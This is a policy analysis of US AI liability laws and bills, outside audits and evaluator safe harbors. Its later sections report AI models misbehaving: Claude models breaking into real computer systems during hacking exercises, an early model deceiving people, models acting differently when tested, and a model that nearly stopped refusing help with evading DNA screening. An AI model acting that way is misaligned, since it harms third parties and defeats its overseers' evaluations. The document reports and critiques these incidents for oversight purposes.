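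In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office presents the law as carrying out a main recommendation of the governor's AI panel. The panel also favored safe harbors for outside evaluators, but the law does not provide them.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct covered AI audits. They may not have financial interests that could impair their independence, seek a job with a company while auditing it, or retaliate against whistleblowers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some requirements.

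AB 1405 gives the state a way to investigate auditors, which the certifiers' annual self-audits would not have done. But legislators weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, while the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to please the company.

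### The pedestrian's family under each version

The main versions would have treated the family's claims very differently:

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit | Claim against the developer | Claim against the company running the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Affirmative defense | Fails without intentional misconduct | Fails without intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Negligence claim needs contrary evidence; strict liability claim unaffected | Unaffected |
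| January 2026 | No special legal effect | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
| Enacted law | Audit to an identified standard is relevant evidence | Ordinary rules, with the audit as evidence | Ordinary rules, with the audit as evidence |

Under the enacted law, the family could use the safety problems the developer noticed to show that it was careless. The developer could point to its audit, and the family could answer that the auditor examined the developer's procedures but never tested the driving software. The developer would have more to gain from a demanding test than under the March 2025 bill, because the court could consider how good the audit was.

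### Similar plans in other states

Ohio's HB 628 resembles California's bill of May 2025. Citizen Portal reports that a witness from Fathom told legislators the draft would create a rebuttable presumption for developers that completed an IVO's process. The witness compared IVOs to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety. The witness also expected schools and health care buyers to be among the first to prefer certified products. If buyers do prefer certified products, some developers would seek certification even without legal protection. TechNet still described HB 628 as a proposal in July 2026, and it does not appear to have become law.

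Minnesota's SF 4636 is another proposal based on the IVO model, and there is no sign that it has passed. According to LawAI, Virginia has directed a state commission to study the model before deciding whether to adopt it. A bill in Congress would also use IVOs but would require the largest developers to hire them.

Connecticut has gone further than the others by enacting a legal benefit for certified companies. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the broad AI law on May 27, 2026. Under the law's pilot program, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. LawAI reports that certification would help companies in court but not shield them entirely.

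A policy institute must evaluate the Connecticut pilot and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). No results are known yet. The evaluation could provide the first direct evidence of whether legal credit for certification leads AI companies to find and fix more flaws. To do so, it would need to compare certified companies with similar ones outside the program and record which flaws the IVOs found and whether companies fixed them.

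## Proposed liability shields in Illinois and Congress

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for certain disasters if they published documents about their own safety testing. Unlike California's first plan, it would not have required developers to satisfy an outside certifier. The bill never left committee, and Illinois instead became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. In Congress, a 2025 bill also offered immunity in exchange for published documents, while two of the main proposals from 2026 would require outside assessments.

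### What SB 3444 would have covered

Under Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

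Oddly, this threshold could have made a developer liable for a smaller disaster but not a larger one. Suppose a negligent developer's model helps someone carry out a chemical attack that seriously injures 90 people, each with damages of $5 million. The developer could owe $450 million, but if the attack seriously injured 110 people instead, it would owe nothing.

The bill did not specify who would have to prove that the developer qualified for protection. That could have mattered a great deal to injured people, who would know little about how the developer had tested its model.

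### Protection for publishing, whatever the test

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at the time of release. The protocol had to summarize how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would count as dangerous, and what the developer might do about them. The developer also had to state "whether and how" it would use outside evaluators, so it could apparently comply by saying it would use none.

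The transparency report had to summarize the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. But the bill set no minimum standard for the tests and did not require a model to pass them. Developers could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving reasons.

Suppose one developer has biologists spend six weeks trying to get its model to help them make a dangerous virus, while another gives its model a short multiple-choice quiz. Both qualify for the shield if they describe their tests accurately and follow their protocols. The first developer may even be in a worse legal position, because it has a detailed report that the second lacks. If the biologists found a weakness that the developer cannot fully repair, their report could help prove recklessness, which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

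The requirement to follow the protocol would have done little to correct this. As under Ohio's cybersecurity law, a developer could have reduced its legal risk by promising less. The requirement also applied only before release, so a developer that promised to monitor its model afterward but did not could have kept the shield.

Developers could skip both documents if they did not reasonably foresee a material difference between a new model and one they had already evaluated. This exception was risky because a developer that assumed two models were alike could miss a change in the new one. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was only slightly better than its predecessor at virology, but an early version had almost stopped refusing requests for help evading DNA screening.

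The bill offered two other routes for developers with a similar safety protocol. They could agree to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The federal route was better designed, because the agency could publish information about its evaluations of released models. But a developer would have qualified by signing, whatever the agency found.

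### Why OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

OpenAI testified in support of the bill. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and said state laws could help if they led toward a federal system. A spokesperson said approaches like this reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons for consistent safety rules, but they do not explain why developers should also get immunity.

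Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would probably have qualified for the same protection. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, called the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and said that transparency laws should make developers accountable (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

Two law professors told Munis that the bill required too little of developers. Anat Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, whereas the bill required proof of intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

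A more serious argument for limiting liability for disasters is that no developer could pay for the largest ones anyway. The usual model is US law on nuclear accidents. It combines strict liability with industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to PPC Land. Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested requiring AI developers to carry insurance. Weil warned against copying the nuclear system without its safety regulation, and pointed out that experts agree much less about how to prevent AI disasters than about how to prevent nuclear accidents.

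SB 3444 adopted only this model's limit on liability. It did not require insurance and, unlike the federal vaccine program, had no regulator to judge the product and no fund for victims.

### How the shield failed

By April, Cunningham had told Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the bill's safe harbor. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes the explanation that OpenAI had been "silent" on the provision and had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

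OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The bill did not require developers to publish a protocol or a transparency report. Publication was only a condition of the shield, so removing the shield would have left almost nothing in the bill. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

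### The audit law Illinois passed instead

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which became law. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), it came out of months of hearings and private talks that included both companies. An earlier bill that Anthropic supported, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Munis. SB 315 contains neither that liability nor SB 3444's shield.

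Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the safety framework and audit requirements for large developers start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's enacted bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large developer as one that trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Every year, it must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has met these and the law's related requirements. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and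 neither may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, but it does not prevent an injured person from seeking the developer's copy through document discovery.

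The law leaves existing rights to sue unchanged. It does not let injured people sue over a violation of the law itself, and a developer cannot use a good audit as a defense. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for hacking abilities but skips the test, and someone later uses the model to attack a hospital, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The hospital would have to bring an ordinary claim, such as negligence, and the audit's account of the skipped test could be useful evidence.

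The main weakness is that developers largely write the standard they have to meet. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards". A developer that promises an easy test and runs it could get a clean report and show it to a jury. The penalties are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply, and $3 million for each later one.

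Publishing the frameworks may still improve them, because a developer that promises much less than its competitors may have to explain why to customers and journalists. The audit also makes empty promises riskier, whereas SB 3444 did not require any outsider to check whether a developer had kept its promises.

### The RISE Act's immunity for professional use

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. It would give AI developers immunity from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and an error by the product harms that client.

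In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product and keep both up to date. The model card describes how the developer evaluated the product, how well it performed and what its limitations are. The specification contains the main instructions that shape the product's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and the ways the product can fail. It could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing.

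These conditions are more useful than SB 3444's because they give information to someone who can act on it. A doctor who knows that a product often miscalculates children's doses can check those doses. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) argues that the bill is not "blanket immunity" and that professionals should remain responsible for their advice. An injured patient could still sue the doctor but would have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the doctor could not reasonably have caught the error.

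The model card must describe the developer's evaluation methods at least as rigorously as its competitors describe theirs, but the bill would not require any particular test. A developer could therefore meet the standard by honestly and thoroughly describing a weak evaluation.

The rule on updates also rewards developers for disclosing a problem rather than fixing it. Suppose a developer discovers the problem with children's doses on March 1. It would have until March 31 to update its documents, but would not have to fix the product. If it did not update them and a wrong dose injured a child in April, the developer would lose its immunity for that injury only if the missing update had caused the injury. A developer that never looked for the problem would not have to update anything until it released a new version.

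The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and the bill would not block state claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation. As with SB 3444, a test that revealed a serious danger could therefore make it easier to sue a developer that did not fix it. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

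### Required assessments in the 2026 federal bills

The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, came out while SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and took adequate precautions against catastrophic risks. The forum's detailed summary mentions no protection in court for developers that get a good report.

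The draft would also stop states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. This would probably suspend much of SB 315, perhaps before Illinois developers had undergone many audits. Generally applicable laws would survive, so people could presumably still bring ordinary negligence claims. But the Future of Life Institute has proposed a state law that would make only frontier developers strictly liable, and courts would have to decide whether a law like that regulates the development of models or only the harm they cause.

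Obernolte is also the named sponsor of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act, dated July 22, 2026. It would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. They could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO.

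Unlike an Illinois auditor, the IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves room for disagreement. At least every six months, the IVO would send its findings to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report from the government or delay it while arguing over the wording.

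The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven days to give its opinion of that response. The bill would penalize developers that skip these steps, but would not directly penalize them for refusing a recommended correction. Regulations could make some corrections mandatory, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

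Neither the audit nor the assessment provisions give a developer a defense for a good result. The bill does protect the IVO, which would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless the claimant proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organizations might accept this work without some protection, because one missed flaw could lead to billions of dollars in claims, but the immunity would also cover an IVO that had been careless.

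An IVO could still lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The exception gives the IVO a reason to report flaws even when its client would prefer that it didn't. This makes the rule better than the one in California's 2025 bill, which allowed the state to punish certifiers for significant harm even if they had given warning.

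The main differences between the proposals and the Illinois law are:

| Bill | Is an outside review required? | Who hires the reviewer? | What protects the developer in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No | The developer, if it wants one | Publishing its documents and following its protocol before release |
| SB 315 (enacted) | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | The developer | No special protection for a good audit |
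| RISE Act | No | The developer, if it wants one | Publishing and updating its documents |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, by an IVO every six months | The developer | No known protection for a good report |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, a yearly audit, plus IVO assessments for very large developers | The developer | No defense in the audit or assessment provisions |

### The federal debate over an exemption

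In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption for AI developers. Moore reports that during the Illinois negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly asked for a single set of federal rules rather than an exemption, and OpenAI had already disowned SB 3444's shield.

Federal rules could reduce developers' liability even without an explicit exemption. If Congress replaced state AI laws with federal fines alone, injured people could lose claims under those laws. The wording of a clause that overrides state law, like the one in the Great American AI Act, therefore matters as much as whether a bill contains a liability shield.

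Other proposals include a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October and a Senate draft with a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Good testing can help a developer show that it met this duty, but does not by itself guarantee protection. None of the federal proposals appears to have become law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

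### A voluntary test with a shield or a required test without one

In the earlier example of the coding assistant, the company chose the shallow test when any completed test earned a full defense, and expected harm fell only from $10 million to $9 million. SB 3444 would have created a similar incentive for the disasters it covered, although publishing a weak test might have embarrassed some developers into running a better one.

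Now suppose the law requires the deep test and offers no shield. The company must test even if it fears the record this creates. If it finds the flaw, a repair costs $8 million. With a 30% chance that injured customers recover their losses, its expected liability for the $50 million in future harm is $15 million, so it makes the repair. Expected harm falls to $1 million, because the test misses one flaw in ten.

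If the chance of recovery is only 10%, the expected liability is $5 million, and the company leaves the flaw in place. The company has complied with the law, but expected harm is still $10 million. A testing requirement therefore needs to be paired with either a duty to fix the flaws found or a serious threat of liability.

The test report may create that threat. The company gains by repairing the flaw once the chance of recovery exceeds 16%, and a dated report showing that it knew of the flaw could easily raise the chance above that level. When testing is compulsory, the same evidence that discourages voluntary testing can therefore encourage repairs, a benefit that an audit privilege would remove.

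The law also has to ensure that the required test is a good one. If the law in the example allowed any test, the company would choose the shallow one because it costs less overall. SB 315 leaves most of the choice of test to developers. The FRONTIER Act gives an outsider more say, but still lets the developer choose and pay that outsider.

Voluntary testing has an advantage when nobody knows which tests to require. Developers often learn about new dangers before officials do, and a fixed list of tests could soon be out of date. A law that relies on voluntary testing for this reason should reward unexpected findings, which neither SB 3444 nor the RISE Act would have done. A narrow liability waiver for flaws that a developer finds, reports and fixes would do this better, and a legislature could combine it with a required minimum test.

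For the disasters that SB 3444 covered, requiring tests without offering a shield is the better choice. Liability is already a weak incentive to prevent very large harms, and a shield would weaken it further. A legislature that requires tests should also state that claimants can obtain the results, because *Dowling* left open whether reviews required by the government can be kept secret.

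## Who tests frontier AI models, and what the law does with the results

A developer can have its lawyers direct its tests, invite outside reviewers, or leave testing to researchers it has no ties to. Most of the laws and bills above let the developer choose, although the choice affects how likely anyone is to find a flaw and who learns about it.

### Tests that lawyers direct

The law firm DLA Piper sells a service it calls legal red teaming and has published papers promoting it since 2024. Lawyers and data scientists attack a client's AI system, looking for outputs that could break the law, such as discriminatory advice or leaked personal data. Because the client is paying for legal advice, attorney-client privilege may keep the findings out of court.

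Suppose a team like this finds that an AI hiring assistant gives older applicants lower scores. The privilege would normally cover the lawyers' report and the data scientists' messages explaining their results. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects communications, not the facts they contain. A rejected applicant who sues cannot read the report, but can question an engineer under oath about how the system scores older people, or hire an expert to repeat the test.

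The privilege may also fail if the company would have run the tests anyway. A court made Premera Blue Cross hand over its technology audits for this reason. Work-product immunity separately protects documents written because of an expected lawsuit, but a court can still order a company to produce the factual parts if the claimant has a substantial need for them and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. A claimant would have a good argument for such an order if the developer had deleted the version of the model its lawyers tested.

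A company's lawyers have a reason to limit a privileged report on a flaw to a few managers and the engineers who must fix it, much as they do with investigations of data breaches. Probably nobody outside the company learns of the flaw. Most federal courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else too. A developer that wants to keep the privilege therefore has a reason not to show the report to a government institute or an independent evaluator, who might recognize the same flaw in other companies' models.

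Legal red teaming can still make products safer, particularly at a company that would otherwise avoid testing for fear of creating a record. But the lawyers' job is to find liability, and a model's most dangerous ability may not be the one most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Secrecy also conflicts with laws that reward testing, such as the Texas discovery defense, because a company that cites its red team's findings in court could lose the privilege over the rest of the team's work.

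### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Invited reviewers usually publish something, though the developer decides what they may see. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the catastrophic risks from its models up to July 15, including an unreleased one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. In February, it had rated that risk very low.

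Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light if it existed. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had more information a year earlier for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when it also received written answers and interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to redact the October 2026 review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

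The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. Reassurance based on limited abilities weakens with each more capable model. The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

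The public version of the report left out examples that made Jurkovic and colleagues think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer or legislator who read only that version would therefore have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards. Because of the review, anyone who later sues Anthropic over a monitoring failure also knows that a more revealing version exists and can request it in discovery, which Anthropic may not have wanted.

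METR had been more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

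Anthropic prepared changes to the February report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version and still found the conclusion inadequately supported. METR returned to the subject in November, with much wider access, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| METR's review | What METR saw | What METR concluded |
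|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated research | The February report and other non-public material | Risk was very low, but the report did not adequately show it |
| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal August report only | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026, on automated research | The internal August report and extensive other non-public data | Risk was low, but the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

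All three reviews agree with Anthropic's rating, which would help the company in court, but each also contains a criticism that a claimant could quote. Anthropic kept inviting this reviewer back anyway, which suggests it wanted more than a favorable document to show a jury.

### How independent an invited reviewer can be

The wider access in November came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company almost as employees do. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

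Anthropic kept the right to redact and used it heavily on METR's study of AI research at the company, as described above. Redactions were a smaller problem earlier in the year, when METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) points out any redactions that mattered to its conclusions, and METR reported no other important ones.

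*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The paper also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

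The point about authority is the hardest to answer. METR's critical reviews are some evidence that it is willing to displease Anthropic, but no law requires Anthropic to give METR access again after a critical review. The Illinois audit law will partly fix this by requiring a yearly audit, although the developer will still choose the auditor.

### When the test itself does harm

Outside scrutiny uncovered serious problems in two sets of incidents in 2026. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and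 took actions that affected real people and organizations.

The institute published a report on August 4 and no longer enables internet access as standard in such tests.

Anthropic had disclosed three other incidents on July 30, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The partner had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake had connected them. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun, the company noticed that its search had missed a group of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

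Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made during August. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had given Congress a more favorable explanation, in a letter saying that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected to the letter in a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

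The changes are harder to assess than the incidents because the account of them comes from Anthropic. The company planned an independent review by METR, and such a review would be necessary before the company could receive credit for a repair under a find-report-fix rule.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

Anyone with an account can test a public model, but serious testing often breaks the terms of service. To learn whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it, and the company, which sees only a user asking about nerve agents, may close the account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who was documenting that its image generator would reproduce frames from well-known films.

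In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and asked developers to offer a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research.

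A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep because researchers and criminals can type the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or at least explain suspensions and hear appeals. A company that vetted researchers itself could favor those unlikely to embarrass it.

Several companies promised not to take legal action against people who reported conventional security holes, such as a way to read another user's chats. These promises often did not cover research on what a model tells its users. US government policy has a similar gap. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this policy does not clearly cover someone testing a chatbot for racial bias. In October 2024, the Copyright Office declined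 to recommend a copyright exemption for such research, reasoning that the researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' control over access.

The European Union has gone further with its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which asks developers of the most powerful models to give independent evaluators free access. Signatories also agree not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who follow certain rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Developers set the criteria for accepting evaluators, so the code may not help someone working from an ordinary account. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that any company can adopt to cover AI research.

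An outside researcher's report has a legal effect that an internal test doesn't. No privilege covers it, and once the researcher sends it, the developer can no longer deny knowing about the flaw. That gives the developer a strong reason to fix the flaw, but also a reason not to make reporting easy.

### The proposal in Frontier AI Auditing

The safe harbor that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors and outside researchers follows the customs for reporting software vulnerabilities. Unlike EPA's audit policy, it would not reduce a developer's own penalties. To qualify, a tester would have to:

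- act in good faith under rules of engagement disclosed in advance;
- disclose flaws responsibly;
- avoid extracting or misusing sensitive information;
- avoid conduct that would break other laws.

A tester who met these conditions would have protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions. In a dispute, the tester would have to show that they had met the conditions, so the protection would not be blanket immunity. Developers could offer much the same terms by contract, without new legislation.

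Auditors need legal protection because they have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that sues over an honest report after its share price falls. An auditor who feared this might decline to audit the riskiest models, where an independent opinion is most useful.

The main exclusion is meant to prevent cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the audit's scope. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the outside partner built the faulty exercise and Anthropic's models did the hacking. If a statute had protected the partner as a good-faith tester and Anthropic as a company that had paid for testing, the owners of the hacked systems might have had nobody to sue.

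The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, mostly about particular systems | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
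| 3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks, with continuing monitoring | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A review based on a single internal document, like METR's in October, cannot provide much assurance, however good the reviewers are. Among other methods for reaching the upper levels, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving evaluators lasting access inside the company, and they note that US regulators already have such access at large banks and nuclear plants. Connecticut's pilot or a bill like California's could also use the levels, giving more legal credit for a higher one instead of treating every completed audit alike.

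### How a test can satisfy the law and find little

Testing the wrong thing is the easiest way to find few problems. Before Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) tested whether it could automate research and concluded that it probably could not do so reliably on projects lasting several weeks. The question was sensible, but no one could have learned from the answer that the model would attack strangers' systems during a hacking exercise. A test can also examine the right behavior in the wrong setting. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran about 133 million chats with contractors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Tests of the public product could have found the classifiers working perfectly and missed this gap.

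Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow audit scope lets companies meet their commitments in form but not in substance, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit.

Too little effort has a similar effect. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it had only a short time and used simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and it expected that more work would have brought out better performance. In the June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. For the next version, METR (2026) had access for 10 business days and ran only a few evaluations of its own, relying mostly on information from Anthropic. METR disclosed these limits, but they would make no difference under a statute that required only that an independent evaluation take place.

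The UK institute's figures show how much repetition matters. If each run had the same 9-in-43 chance of going wrong, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of missing the problem, and one who ran it ten times would have had about a 10% chance. Both could truthfully say they had tested the model for unauthorized hacking.

Thresholds are another weak point, because a developer whose model scores 62 on a test of dangerous skills can decide afterward that only a 70 would have been alarming. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic also lists two thresholds it changed between its February and August 2026 reports, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The new versions may well be better,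 but passing is weaker evidence of safety when the company can change the threshold after learning roughly what its models can do.

The tested model may also differ from the one the public gets. In 2025, the evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely fixed the problem. Even a clean result from Apollo would not have described the released model. SecureBio's repeated tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also showed that a single update can make a result out of date.

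Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, which was the main concern METR (2026) raised about Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for several of these problems. Auditors would write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. They would check that the system they tested matches the one in use, and the company would agree not to train its models on the test questions. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the system changed enough to undermine them.

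A legislature could make these safeguards conditions of legal protection, which SB 3444 in Illinois would not have done. They suit courts because a judge can check most of them from dated documents, without deciding whether a virology test was hard enough. The testers' effort is harder to judge, but a statute could at least require a record of how many attempts they made, how long they had and which of the model's safeguards were switched off.
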